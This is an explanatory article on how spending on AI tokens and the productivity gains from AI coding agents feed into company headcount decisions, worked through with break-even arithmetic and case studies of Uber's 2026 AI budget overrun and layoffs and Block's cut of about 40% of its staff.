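# How AI costs and productivity gains turn into staff cuts

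## What AI adds to the cost of a team, and the basic arithmetic

Artificial intelligence (AI) that writes text and computer code has become a running cost of office work. A company that buys it for its staff pays more per worker and expects each worker to finish more work. Either change can lead the company to reduce its headcount, the number of people it employs.

People often confuse three reasons for cutting staff because of AI. A company may find that fewer workers can now produce all it needs. It may have a fixed budget, so any spending on AI has to come out of payroll. Or it may cut payroll to help pay for capital expenditure, meaning long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, in which case the workers who leave need not be those whose work AI can do. Cuts of this third kind depend on the company's finances as a whole. Simple arithmetic for a team of ten engineers can explain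 much about the other two.

### Tokens, agents and the bill

Vendors charge for most business use of AI by the token, a small piece of text. ABC News' *AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as workplaces look to cut tech spending* (2026) puts a token at about three quarters of a word. Customers pay a higher rate for output, the text the model writes, than for input, the text it reads. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* currently lists one of the strongest models on sale at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, a question of 1,000 tokens with an answer of 500 costs about three cents.

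Agents cost far more than chat assistants. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps on its own. A coding agent, for example, opens files, changes the program, runs the tests and tries again. At every step the software sends the model the whole history of the session, and the customer pays for that text each time, though at a steep discount where the vendor keeps a stored copy. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), Bai, Huang and colleagues ran eight models from 2025 on 500 real software problems, four times each. The agents used roughly 1,000 times as many tokens as a chat about code, and input made up most of the cost. Costs were also hard to predict. On the same problem, the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as much. More expensive runs did not reliably produce better results, and in many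 of them the agent kept reopening and re-editing the same files.

This pattern of use has changed how vendors charge. Under per-seat pricing, a company pays a flat monthly fee for each user regardless of use, while under metered pricing it pays for tokens. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, sold its coding assistant Copilot to businesses at $19 or $39 per user a month. When GitHub (2026) moved to metered billing on June 1, it kept those fees but turned each into a credit of the same value, and it charges for further use at published token rates. GitHub said that a quick question and an autonomous coding session of several hours could cost the customer the same, and that it had been absorbing much of the extra cost. *Anthropic shifts enterprise billing to token-based pricing* (Tarre, 2026) reported that Anthropic had made a similar move by April, charging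 $20 a month per seat for technical staff and $10 for others, requiring a monthly spending commitment, and billing all usage on top. Anthropic says the seat fee now covers access but no tokens.

The difference matters a lot to a finance department, because a seat has a small, known price, while a metered bill grows with use and may not shrink when token prices fall. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) estimates that token prices fell by more than 90% in about three years, but that a team of agents working in parallel uses about seven times as many tokens as an ordinary session.

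### The AI bill as a share of what a worker costs

The AI bill is best compared with a worker's loaded cost, *w*, which is what one employee costs the firm in a year, including pay, benefits, taxes and overhead. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation Summary* (2026) puts wages at 70% of private employers' compensation costs in June and benefits, including payroll taxes, at 30%. At that ratio, an engineer with a $140,000 salary would cost $200,000 before overhead such as office space.

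Suppose each of the ten engineers has a loaded cost of $200,000. That is close to what US employers paid in March for a worker at the 90th percentile of wages, which was $94.96 an hour, or about $197,500 over a year of 2,080 hours (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). It may be a little low for American software engineers. CloudZero, which sells software for tracking computing costs, uses $250,000 in its own planning, and the investor Tunguz uses $224,000 for a senior engineer.

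The AI cost ratio, *k*, is yearly AI spending per worker divided by loaded cost. In the example, the firm spends $20,000 a year on AI for each engineer, so *k* is 10%. That is about $1,670 a month, towards the top of the $500 to $2,000 range that *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* gives for heavy use of agents. Typical spending is much lower. Anthropic reports an average of $150 to $250 a month per developer for its coding agent, Claude Code, which would put *k* at around 1%.

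AI spending per employee varies widely between companies. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* draws on the spending of more than 70,000 US businesses that use the company's payment services. The median firm spent $11.38 per employee a month on AI, the top 10% spent $611 and the top 1% spent $7,449. The top figure comes to about $89,000 a year, which Tunguz divides by the engineer's $224,000 to get a *k* of 40%. That ratio is approximate because Ramp's average covers all employees, not only engineers.

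A firm's own choices also affect *k*, not just its suppliers'. Fortune (2026) reported that the top 1% cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August. *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, by Ramp's economist Kharazian, describes businesses that now make a cheaper model the default for everyone.

Some of the more dramatic claims about AI costs look smaller when expressed this way. Gartner (2026), a research firm, forecast that AI coding costs would pass the average developer's salary by 2028, but it assumed a global average salary of $2,000 a month, as Slashdot's *Developer AI Token Costs Could Exceed Their Salaries in Two Years* noted. That is $24,000 a year, which would be a *k* of 12% for an engineer in the example. Ratios above 100% do exist. Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now* quotes Bryan Catanzaro, who runs applied deep learning at the chipmaker Nvidia, as saying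 that his team's computing costs are far above its staff costs. But his team develops AI, so its ratio is a poor guide for teams that only use it.

### The break-even rule

The productivity gain, *g*, is the proportional rise in finished, useful output per worker. If *g* is 0.25, each engineer completes 25% more work.

Let each worker produce *q* units of output a year before AI arrives. One unit then costs *w*/*q*. With AI, each worker costs *w*(1 + *k*) and produces *q*(1 + *g*), so the cost of a unit becomes:

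*w*(1 + *k*) / *q*(1 + *g*)

The new unit cost divided by the old one is (1 + *k*)/(1 + *g*), so AI lowers the cost of a unit of output only when the productivity gain, *g*, exceeds the AI cost ratio, *k*. The break-even gain, at which unit cost doesn't change, equals *k*. In the example, *k* is 10% and *g* is 25%, so the ratio is 1.10/1.25, or 0.88. If an engineer used to finish 100 units of work a year at $2,000 each, with AI they finish 125 at $1,760 each, which is 12% cheaper.

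The rule applies to any proposed AI budget. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that something was wrong if a $500,000 engineer was not using $250,000 in tokens, according to ABC News. At that rate *k* is 50%, and the engineer has to produce 50% more to cover the cost of the tokens. CloudZero caps AI spending at $5,000 per engineer a month, or $60,000 a year, and notes that the caps of four engineers add up to about the cost of one new hire. At its loaded cost of $250,000 per engineer, *k* is 24%. Four engineers at the cap cost $1.24 million and five without AI cost $1.25 million, so the four have to be about 25% more productive to match the output of the five.

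For the average US firm, the expected productivity gain from AI looks only slightly larger than the cost. Senior executives surveyed for *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) expected to spend an average of $2,068 per employee this year, including hardware, training and support as well as software. That is about 2% of the cost of an average private-sector worker. In earlier research by the same group, executives expected AI to raise productivity by 2.25% over three years. The comparison is loose because it sets one year's spending against a three-year forecast. The average is also much higher than what most firms planned to spend, since more than half planned to spend no more than $200 per employee.

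Much depends on what *g* includes. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) gives a break-even rule for a single task, under which a firm uses AI if the computing cost, including retries, plus the paid time for review and correction is no more than the cost of a person doing the task. Suppose an engineer costs $100 an hour and a task takes an hour by hand. If checking and correcting the AI's version takes 48 minutes, or $80 of the engineer's time, the firm can spend up to $20 on tokens. The engineer now completes 1.25 tasks an hour, so *g* is 25%. At the $20 limit, the tokens for those 1.25 tasks cost $25, so *k* is also 25% of the hourly cost, and the task rule and the team rule give the same break-even point.

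Review time therefore belongs in *g*, where it reduces the number of tasks an engineer finishes. A firm that also adds it to the AI bill counts it twice. The more common mistake is probably leaving it out. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* lists several uses of engineers' time that don't appear on the vendor's invoice: 45 to 90 minutes to write the specification for a medium-sized feature, 4.3 minutes to check each AI suggestion, and the hours senior engineers spend repairing defects.

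### The same gain, three different teams

A fall in unit cost does not fix the size of the team. That depends on what the firm holds constant.

Suppose the firm holds output constant. Economists often assume this for simplicity. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), for example, assumes that a task is done as many times after AI arrives as before. If *N* people used to do the work and each now produces 1 + *g* times as much, the firm needs *N*/(1 + *g*) of them. For the ten engineers, this is 10/1.25, or 8. Each costs $220,000 with AI, so the firm spends $1.76 million instead of $2 million. The 25% productivity gain therefore removes 20% of the jobs. In general, a gain of *g* removes *g*/(1 + *g*) of the jobs, which is always less than *g*.

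Suppose instead that the budget is constant. The firm had *N* × *w* to spend and each worker now costs *w*(1 + *k*), so it can afford *N*/(1 + *k*) people. At $220,000 each, a $2 million budget pays for about 9.1 engineers. With the 25% gain, they produce what 11.4 engineers did before, which is about 14% more output for the same money.

The fixed-budget formula does not include *g*, so the cut from ten engineers to 9.1 depends only on the AI bill and would be the same even if AI added nothing to output. In that case, the firm would have 9% fewer engineers and get 9% less work done. A manager who says that AI "made the team smaller" may be describing a cut like this, which is not evidence that AI replaced anyone's work.

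A company on a fixed budget has to cut more staff if its AI bill is unpredictable. *Joint Optimization of Human Headcount and Stochastic AI Resource Capacity* (Montes de Oca, 2026) models a company that divides a fixed monthly budget between engineers and tokens. If token use is steady, the model's budget line reduces to the formula above. If it is erratic, a company that wants to be, say, 95% sure of staying within budget also has to keep money in reserve, which leaves less for engineers. Suppose that each engineer's monthly AI spending has a standard deviation equal to its average, about $1,670, and is independent of the other engineers' spending. The reserve is then around $8,000 a month, and the company can afford about 8.7 engineers instead of 9.1, even before a small further allowance for the rare very large bill.

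Finally, the firm can keep all ten engineers. It then spends $2.2 million, $200,000 more than before, and gets 25% more output. Unit cost falls by 12%, as in the other two cases.

### What happens when the gain is smaller or larger

The 25% gain is an assumption, and the results are sensitive to it. With *k* still at 10%:

| Gain (*g*) | Change in unit cost | Output fixed: team and spending | Budget fixed ($2m): team and output | All ten kept ($2.2m): output |
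|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +10% | 10 engineers, $2.20m | 9.1 engineers, −9% | unchanged |
| 5% | +4.8% | 9.5 engineers, $2.10m | 9.1 engineers, −4.5% | +5% |
| 10% | none | 9.1 engineers, $2.00m | 9.1 engineers, unchanged | +10% |
| 25% | −12% | 8 engineers, $1.76m | 9.1 engineers, +14% | +25% |
| 50% | −27% | 6.7 engineers, $1.47m | 9.1 engineers, +36% | +50% |

At a gain of 5% the firm is below break-even. It could do the same amount of work with 9.5 engineers, but would pay about $95,000 a year more than it paid for ten without AI. If its budget is fixed, it will produce less than it did before.

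When the productivity gain is 10%, *g* equals *k*, so the fixed-output and fixed-budget formulas give the same team size. Above 10%, holding output constant removes more jobs than holding the budget constant, and below 10% it removes fewer. For a firm with a small productivity gain, the cost of AI is therefore a bigger threat to jobs than the gain itself.

Executives appear to expect smaller staff cuts than they would if output stayed fixed. In research by Barrero and colleagues, executives who forecast a 2.25% productivity gain over three years also forecast a 1.2% fall in headcount. With fixed output, headcount would fall 2.2%. Together, the two forecasts imply that output will rise about 1%, so these executives expect somewhat under half of the productivity gain to go into extra production.

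### How ten engineers become eight

A firm can lay off two engineers, or it can rely on attrition, waiting for staff to quit or retire and not replacing them. This is usually possible in the United States. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Summary* (2026) reports 3.4 million quits in September, against 1.6 million layoffs and discharges. Employers hired 5.4 million people that month, so a pause in hiring can shrink a workforce quickly even if no one is dismissed.

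A growing firm may not cut staff. If a firm with 10 engineers needs 25% more output next year, it would have to expand to 12.5 engineers without AI. With a 25% productivity gain from AI, it can stay at 10. The arithmetic is the same as in the fixed-output case, but the firm avoids hiring new engineers instead of cutting existing jobs. Counts of AI-attributed job cuts leave out these unfilled jobs because they include only announced cuts for which the employer names AI as the reason.

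### What the arithmetic assumes

The formulas treat workers as identical, but a firm may change the mix of people as well as their number. Cohen (2026), in *Our AI agent experience*, describes scrapping several marketing jobs that paid $60,000 and hiring one person at a far higher salary. In such a case *w* rises, and the percentage cut in headcount is larger than the percentage cut in payroll. AI use also varies between workers, so one engineer may have a *k* of 1% and a colleague on the same team a *k* of 30%.

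They also allow fractions of a job, but a firm cannot employ 9.1 engineers. With nine, it spends $1.98 million, has $20,000 left over and gets 12.5% more output, not 14%. If the gain is only 5%, a firm that needs to maintain its output cannot let anyone go, because nine engineers would produce slightly too little. Small teams therefore tend to keep the same headcount when gains are small, while a department of a thousand could cut 48 jobs with the same 5% gain.

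The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that the firm measures output correctly. ABC News reported that in early 2026 some technology executives treated high token consumption as a sign of a good employee. But tokens are a cost and don't measure results. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) proposes counting verified, solved tasks per million tokens. It prices human supervision at the loaded wage, starting from 15 minutes per attempt. For an engineer at $100 an hour, supervision costs $25 per attempt, or $50 per solved task if half of the attempts fail. A firm that counts drafts or lines of code could easily record a 25% gain when the true gain is under 10%, and then cut two engineers whose work it still needs.

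The values of *g* and *k* are also not independent. In Montes de Oca's model, extra tokens raise output per engineer up to a point, after which engineers spend so much time reviewing what the AI produces that output falls. A gain in one step also adds little to total output if another step, such as testing or legal approval, is the bottleneck.

Even if a firm knew *g* and *k* exactly, it would still have to choose whether to keep eight, nine or ten engineers. The choice depends partly on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity sold rises when the price falls by 1%. A firm has a reason to keep all ten if its customers would buy much more at a lower price, but if they want only what they already get, it has little use for the extra output and may prefer the $240,000 saving. A department head with a fixed budget of $2 million may never weigh these options, and may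 respond to a $200,000 AI bill by not replacing the next engineer who resigns.

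## Uber: AI token bills weighed against new hires

Uber, the ride-hailing and delivery company, had to weigh the cost of AI against new hires in 2026. It had spent its yearly budget for AI coding tools by April, told investors in May that it would hire more slowly to offset the cost, and by August had stopped that cost from growing. Its executives discussed the tradeoff in public, and not all of them thought it was worthwhile.

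### The budget runs out

Uber set its 2026 budgets in November 2025, a month before a new generation of models came out. Quartz, citing Forbes, reported that the share of Uber's engineers using Claude Code rose from about a third in February to 84% in March. Uber had encouraged this with an internal leaderboard that ranked teams by their total use of AI tools, according to Angelo (2026) in *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months*. In April the technology chief, Praveen Neppalli Naga, disclosed that Uber had already spent its AI budget for the year. He had used $1,200 of tokens himself in a two-hour demonstration.

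On May 6, during Uber's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive Dara Khosrowshahi said that the company's growing investment in AI "will be offset by slower head count growth". He thought this would be well worth it if each employee could do 20%, 30%, 50% or 100% more work. Finance chief Balaji Krishnamurthy said that Uber had underestimated AI tools when it set its budget, had since raised that budget, and was weighing the extra spending against additional hires.

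These remarks combine two reasons for a smaller team, a fixed budget and higher productivity.

Uber's president and chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said in a podcast interview later in May that Uber might be shipping more, but that it was very hard to link its usage figures to, say, 25% more useful consumer features. Without that link, he said, the trade between tokens and headcount becomes harder to justify. He added that engineers may treat the tools as free because they don't pay for them.

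At an investor conference at the end of May, Krishnamurthy said that Uber had slowed hiring across the company and that engineering hiring for the rest of the year would be significantly lower than planned. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Uber's CFO Just Said the Quiet Part Out Loud* (2026) called this perhaps the clearest example yet of AI producing tangible returns. That seems too generous, because a company that cuts hiring to pay for tokens will report slower hiring even if the tokens produce nothing.

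Uber also limited each employee to $1,500 of tokens a month on each AI coding tool, according to an early June Bloomberg report quoted in *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (Willison, 2026). The limit covered only agentic coding software, such as Claude Code and Cursor, and spending on one tool did not count against the limit for another.

### What the cap is worth in engineers

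Willison assumed that an engineer actively uses two tools, which at the cap cost $3,000 a month, or $36,000 a year. He compared this with the $330,000 median pay package that the salary site Levels.fyi reports for Uber's software engineers in the United States. The AI cost ratio, *k*, is then about 11%, so an engineer who spends the full allowance has to produce about 11% more to cover the cost.

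Uber has around 5,000 engineers. If all of them reached the cap on two tools, the company would pay $180 million a year, enough to cover the pay of 545 engineers. A company on a fixed budget would have to give up fewer than that, because each engineer it goes without also saves $36,000 in tokens. The fixed-budget formula gives 5,000/1.109, or about 4,508 engineers, a reduction of roughly 490.

The $180 million is a ceiling, and actual spending was probably far below it. According to Forbes figures that Quartz cites, a typical Uber engineer used $150 to $250 worth of tokens a month in the spring, and the heaviest users used $500 to $2,000 worth.

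| AI spending per engineer, per month | Yearly bill for 5,000 engineers | *k*, at $330,000 | Fewer engineers on a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 | $9m | 0.5% | 27 |
| $250 | $15m | 0.9% | 45 |
| $2,000 | $120m | 7.3% | 339 |
| $3,000 (two tools at the cap) | $180m | 10.9% | 492 |

At the typical bill, tokens would displace a few dozen engineers out of 5,000. The pay figure adds some uncertainty. Benefits and payroll taxes push the loaded cost above $330,000, which lowers *k*. Engineers outside the United States usually earn less, so the same cap is a larger share of their cost.

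The amounts are also small next to Uber's spending on research and development, which was $3.4 billion in 2025. The ceiling is about 5% of that, and the typical bill is less than half of 1%. In the first quarter of 2026, Uber spent $951 million on research and development, about $135 million (nearly 17%) more than a year earlier. At $250 a month each, 5,000 engineers would account for less than $4 million of that increase. Even if every engineer had spent $2,000 a month from January to April, Uber would have paid $40 million, so going over that budget line can't have put much strain on the company.

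### How Uber stopped the bill from growing

On August 27, Uber published an account of its AI costs by one of its senior engineers. Medisetty (2026), in *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale*, reports that weekly requests from agents to AI models rose 9.4 times between February and August, while total AI spending had been roughly stable since April. He breaks spending down into six terms that multiply:

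users × sessions per user × turns per session × requests per turn × tokens per request × price per token

A turn is one instruction from the engineer, and the agent may send the model many requests to carry it out. Uber wanted the first two terms to grow, so it worked on the other four.

Uber lowered its average price per token by sending each kind of work to the cheapest model that did it well, a practice known as model routing. For its code-review agent, for example, it built a test from real code changes with known bugs, then compared models on the bugs they found, their false alarms and the cost of each review. Agents often hand parts of a job to helper agents, and Uber now gives the helpers a weaker, cheaper model unless an engineer chooses otherwise. Medisetty calls this the most effective default setting. In *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps*, Mills (2026) reports that Naga credited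 part of the saving to trials of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Several changes reduced the tokens in each request. The agent resends the session history with every request, and Uber's software now condenses that history when it reaches 400,000 tokens, even on models that can handle a million. In a session with more than 100 tools installed, the tool descriptions used to add 50,000 to 70,000 tokens. The agent now looks up a tool only when it needs one.

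Uber also switched from storing engineers' session histories for five minutes to storing them for an hour. Vendors charge a tenth of the normal input rate to reread a stored history, but storing it costs 1.25 times the normal rate for five minutes or twice the normal rate for an hour. At $8 per million tokens, the current input price of Claude Fable 5.2, storing a 200,000-token history costs $2.00 for five minutes or $3.20 for an hour, and each rereading costs 16 cents. Engineers often leave sessions idle for longer than five minutes. After a ten-minute break, a five-minute copy has expired and the software has to store the history again for $2.00, while a one-hour copy can be reread for 16 cents. The $1.84 saved on a single break more than covers the extra $1.20 for longer storage. Uber kept the five-minute option for helper agents, which do short jobs without a pause.

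To cut the number of requests, Uber gave agents a searchable map of its code, data and documents. In Medisetty's example, an agent with the map found the right data table in 38 seconds, while the same model without it searched for 20 minutes and gave a wrong answer. Uber chose to publish this one case, but it illustrates how an agent can run up a bill without producing anything useful.

Uber also shows engineers the running cost of each session on screen and sends messages when someone reaches 50%, 80% and 100% of expected spending. By August, each engineer had one allowance across all interactive tools instead of one per tool, and could move to a higher allowance with a manager's approval. Willison's $36,000 figure was based on separate allowances, so it may no longer be the most an engineer can spend.

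With the model held constant, the cost of 1,000 requests fell almost 34% from its peak to July, and the cost of a session fell 52% from its peak in June. Unlike these unit costs, total spending did not fall, although the title of Mills's article implies that it did. It was higher in August than in February.

The 9.4-fold rise in requests and the stable bill also cover different periods. If the cost of a request falls by 34%, the same money buys about 1.5 times as many requests, far less than 9.4 times. The rest of the growth must have come before April, while the bill was still rising, or from requests to cheaper models.

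### Planning hires from April's bill

In April, an Uber manager would have seen that the year's AI budget had run out in four months and that use was still rising. If costs had risen in line with requests, the August bill would have been more than nine times February's. A manager who planned for that increase would have left many more posts empty than necessary.

Medisetty's figures show why the growth was likely to slow. Weekly users, including non-engineers, rose sevenfold between February and August, so requests per user grew only by a factor of about 1.3 (9.4/7). Most of the increase came from people starting to use agents. This source of growth has nearly run out among engineers, because almost all of them now use AI coding tools. Requests could still grow without new users if agents start more work on their own.

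The cost of the work changed quickly too. Suppose an engineer's tokens cost $2,000 a month in April. With a 34% fall in unit cost, the same requests would cost $1,320 by July. On a fixed budget for 5,000 engineers, the company would then give up 229 jobs instead of 339, or 110 fewer. Recruiting that many engineers takes months, while a company can change its default model in a day.

April's bill was a better guide to total spending, since Uber used its savings to run more agents. Even with a stable bill, Uber would still far exceed its original budget. If the year's budget lasted four months while spending was rising, April's spending was above the average for those months. Eight more months at that level would cost at least twice the original budget, bringing the year's total to at least three times what Uber had planned. So Krishnamurthy still had a cost to offset, though it had stopped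 growing.

Slower hiring suited this uncertainty better than layoffs would have. If token costs fall or the productivity gain turns out to be small, a company that has only postponed hires can resume hiring without having laid off anyone who knows its systems.

### What happened to Uber's headcount

In May, Krishnamurthy had explained Uber's slower hiring of engineers as a trade between two costs. On August 5, in Uber's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), he gave a different reason, saying that code output per engineer had doubled and that this had allowed the company to add engineers more slowly. He called the evidence early and said that there was "a lot more nuance" to it. Code output is a weak measure of finished, useful work, and doubling it does not answer Macdonald's question about features. However, a productivity gain of less than 1% would cover an engineer's typical token bill of $250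 a month.

Uber's total workforce kept growing in the first half of 2026, while its executives said they were restraining hiring. It rose almost 8%, from about 34,000 employees at the end of 2025, according to Sriram, in *Uber to lay off 10% of staff in biggest cuts since COVID*, to about 36,600 on June 30, according to Axios' *Uber to cut 10% of workforce* (2026).

Cuts came first in other departments. IBTimes UK's *Uber Cut 23% of Its HR Staff* reports that Uber made the human resources cut days after its AI budget ran out, but the timing alone does not show that the cut helped pay for AI. CX Dive, a trade publication on customer service, reported that Uber cut 10% of its customer service staff in July. AI is a more plausible cause there, since Krishnamurthy said it should lower costs in customer support. He said that Uber had cut a couple of organisations by 10% to 20% during the quarter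 and that the savings were modest.

On September 2, Uber announced that it would cut about 3,300 jobs, roughly 10% of its staff. In his memo to employees, *Building a simpler, faster Uber* (2026), Khosrowshahi blamed layers of management and too much coordination between teams. He did not mention AI. Uber nearly halved the number of teams in which a manager had only one or two reports. It also reduced the number of managers by 20%, moving some to non-managerial jobs, The National reported in *Uber to cut 3300 jobs in management overhaul* (2026).

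The token bill is too small to explain a cut of this size. Even at $100,000 each, including benefits and overhead, 3,300 jobs would cost $330 million a year, nearly twice the $180 million ceiling for engineers' tokens. The savings are more likely to go to driverless taxis. *Uber is cutting 3,300 jobs despite double-digit growth as it makes room* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Uber expects to commit $10 billion to bringing them to market, and Khosrowshahi wrote in his memo that the savings would go into growth and innovation. According to *Uber's CEO says cutting 3,300 corporate jobs could help lower the price* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he told investors a week later that the savings would also pay for lower prices, and that AI was partly behind "real tailwinds" in productivity. AI may have made the cut easier, but there is little evidence that it was the main cause.

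The effect on engineers is less clear. The September memo combined two engineering and science groups but did not give the number of engineering jobs lost. AAIF's *How Uber Runs 60,000 AI Agent Tasks Per Week With MCP*, an account of a conference talk earlier in the year, puts the number of engineers at more than 5,000. In August, The Stack's *Practically all of Uber's engineers are on the AI train* put it at 4,500 to 5,000. These figures are too rough to establish that the number fell. The best-supported conclusion is that Uber has fewer engineers than it had planned to have, at least partly because it chose to spend on AI instead.

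### Spending at other companies

Other companies also overspent on AI tokens. *The Pulse*, an April 2026 issue of the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter, collected accounts from developers and managers at fifteen companies. At two of them, one large and one very small, token spending had risen about tenfold in six months. A start-up with seven developers had gone from spending about $200 per developer a month to $3,000. A finance company with about 2,000 staff had planned a limit of $100 per user, but people used it up in three to five working days.

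The amounts vary enormously, as a comparison with the $200,000 engineer from the basic arithmetic shows:

| Company | AI spending per person, per month | Share of a $200,000 loaded cost |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, typical engineer in spring | $150–250 | 0.9–1.5% |
| Games studio that found the price too high | $200 | 1.2% |
| Infrastructure company, founder's working figure | $2,000 | 12% |
| Uber, two tools at the cap | $3,000 | 18% |
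| Start-up with seven developers | $3,000 | 18% |
| Ramp's top 1% of firms | about $7,500 | 45% |
| Financial technology company, heaviest users | about $10,400 ($500 a working day) | 63% |

Uber's cap is 18% of the cost of this engineer but 11% of the median pay of Uber's own engineers, so the same token bill is smaller relative to pay at a company with expensive staff. The founder of the infrastructure company made the same point to Gergely, asking why anyone should worry about $24,000 a year when engineers already cost $200,000 to $400,000 in cash.

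About half of the companies had decided to let spending rise and start measuring its effects. The others set cheaper default models or imposed limits. One software company cut costs by 30% by changing its default model, which is close to Uber's saving per request.

Few of the replies mentioned hiring. A healthcare company whose traffic was growing more than tenfold a year said it was coping with the same team. An engineer at a large financial technology company wondered whether management would cut back on hiring, but had heard nothing definite. None of the people Gergely quotes described layoffs made to pay for tokens. The companies are anonymous and he did not select them at random, so the survey is better evidence of the range of responses than of how common each is.

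In Ramp's data, which cover far more companies, the top 1% spent less than $600 per employee a month on AI in mid-2023, according to ERE, a publication for recruiters. They now spend about $7,500, almost half of the $16,000 a month that ERE gives as the cost of an average American software engineer. ERE predicted that spending would not stay below an engineer's salary for long, but the group's spending then fell by nearly 10% in August. Uber's $180 million ceiling comes to about $410 a month for each of its 36,600 employees, less than the $611 that Ramp reports for the top 10% of firms.

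Nvidia and a few AI companies are at the upper extreme. Jensen Huang expects a well-paid engineer to use enough tokens to put *k* at 50%, more than four times Uber's *k* at the cap. Nvidia sells the chips that produce the tokens, so Huang has a commercial interest in high token budgets. ERE reports that some divisions of Nvidia spend more on AI than on salaries, and that Mercor, which recruits experts to help train AI models, does too. Both companies are poor guides for firms that only use AI.

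By June, AT&T, Meta and Walmart had also begun to restrict AI use, and Amazon had dropped its leaderboard of AI use, according to *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026). Such limits reduce the pressure on hiring budgets because they cap *k*. They may also lower the productivity gain if they stop people from using agents where agents help. Several companies in Gergely's survey rejected limits for this reason, as they did not yet know how much the most capable tools were worth to them.

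### Why total bills rise while token prices fall

Rogelberg (2026), in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*, cites an index from the data company Silicon Data, in which the price of a token has fallen by more than 90% since 2023 while spending on language models has doubled since late 2025. These two figures cover different periods, so they cannot be combined. According to figures from the consultancy Bain, which Rogelberg also cites, the cost of a token halved between December 2024 and December 2025, while the number of tokens used grew by 450%, to 5.5 times the earlier level. The total bill was therefore 2.75 times as large, whereas it would have stayed constant if companies had only doubled their use.

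Rogelberg describes this as the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient. When something becomes cheaper to use, people may find so many new uses for it that they spend more in total. Uber fits the pattern in part, since it lowered its unit costs and used the savings to run more agents, but its total spending has stayed level since April.

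Lower prices are probably only one cause. The shift from chat assistants to agents also raises the bill, and many customers move to more expensive models or settings as these appear. A director at one of Gergely's companies said his firm had switched to a much higher effort setting, which makes the model produce more text as it reasons, and was using it even for trivial tasks. Each code change cost much more as a result, although the price per token had not changed.

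Cheaper tokens are therefore unlikely to shrink a company's AI bill. Angelo cites a Gartner forecast that running a very large model will cost AI companies 90% less in 2030 than in 2025. Gartner does not expect business customers to save as much, because agents will need more tokens and vendors will keep part of the savings.

### Do vendors sell tokens below cost?

ERE argues that companies are restructuring their workforces around AI prices that cannot last. It cites OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which show revenue of about $13 billion and costs of $34 billion. It concludes that OpenAI sells tokens for less than they cost to develop and deliver, and that prices will rise once customers depend on AI, as happened with taxi apps and video streaming.

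The accounts support only part of this. They show that OpenAI's revenue did not cover its total costs, but those costs include research and the training of future models, so the company could still make money on each token it sells to a business. If a customer pays $10 for tokens that cost $6 to produce, the sale reduces the company's loss. To show that vendors sell below the cost of delivery, ERE would need figures for what it costs them to run the models for paying customers.

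The evidence of a subsidy is better for individuals. Willison pays $100 a month each for plans from Anthropic and OpenAI, and estimates that he uses about $1,000 of tokens a month from each at business prices. But larger companies such as Uber can no longer buy these plans. They already pay by the token, with small discounts at best. Companies in Gergely's survey that spent more than $5 million a year with Anthropic had received no discount.

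Competition also limits how far vendors can raise prices. Constellation Research's *Uber controls token spend, outlines AI use cases* quotes Krishnamurthy as saying that Uber has already moved some of its work to open-weight models. A large price rise would give other customers a reason to do the same, at least for simpler tasks.

The more heavily a company uses AI, the more a rise in token prices threatens its hiring plan. If token prices doubled and use stayed the same, an Uber engineer's typical bill would rise from $250 to $500 a month, and *k* would rise from 0.9% to 1.8%. For an engineer at the cap on both tools, *k* would rise from 11% to 22%. On a fixed budget for 5,000 engineers, the first increase would eliminate about 44 more jobs and the second about 400.

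## Block: cutting two-fifths of the staff in one step

Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, cut about 40% of its staff at once in February 2026 and named AI as the reason. Its executives talked about productivity and said a much smaller staff could now do the work, whereas Uber's had talked mainly about the cost of AI. The productivity gain Block reported is large, but too small to explain the whole cut.

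### The February decision

Chief executive Jack Dorsey announced in Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter* on February 26 that the company would shrink from more than 10,000 people to just under 6,000. More than 4,000 would leave or enter consultation, a formal process that some countries require before dismissals. CryptoSlate reported that Block had 10,205 full-time employees at the end of 2025. Dorsey wrote that a much smaller team with AI tools "can do more and do it better", and that he expected most companies to make similar changes within a year.

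In *Block's CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months* (Estrada, 2026), Amrita Ahuja, then both finance chief and chief operating officer, said that developer productivity had risen 40% per engineer since September, helped by Goose, an agent that Block built itself. The team built one loan-risk model in a fraction of the full quarter it would previously have taken. Ahuja said Block had no overall target for the cut. Managers planned it from the bottom up, but they had to keep the company's platforms reliable, protect its compliance and risk work, and still be able to deliver its planned products.

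Less than three weeks earlier, Bloomberg had reported that up to 10% of the staff were at risk. The Block, a news site with no connection to the company, relayed that report in *Jack Dorsey's Block looking to cut up to 10% of workforce* (2026) and listed two earlier rounds of cuts, of about 1,000 jobs in January 2024 and 931 in March 2025. Dorsey now wanted to avoid further rounds. In a post quoted in American Banker's *Block's AI-driven staff purge comes with a warning*, he wrote that he could cut gradually over months or years or act at once, and that repeated cuts destroy morale. Ahuja added that a series of small cuts would have forced the company to keep reorganising.

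The people who lost their jobs received 20 weeks of base salary, plus a week for each year of service. They also received six months of health cover and $5,000, and their shares continued to vest until May.

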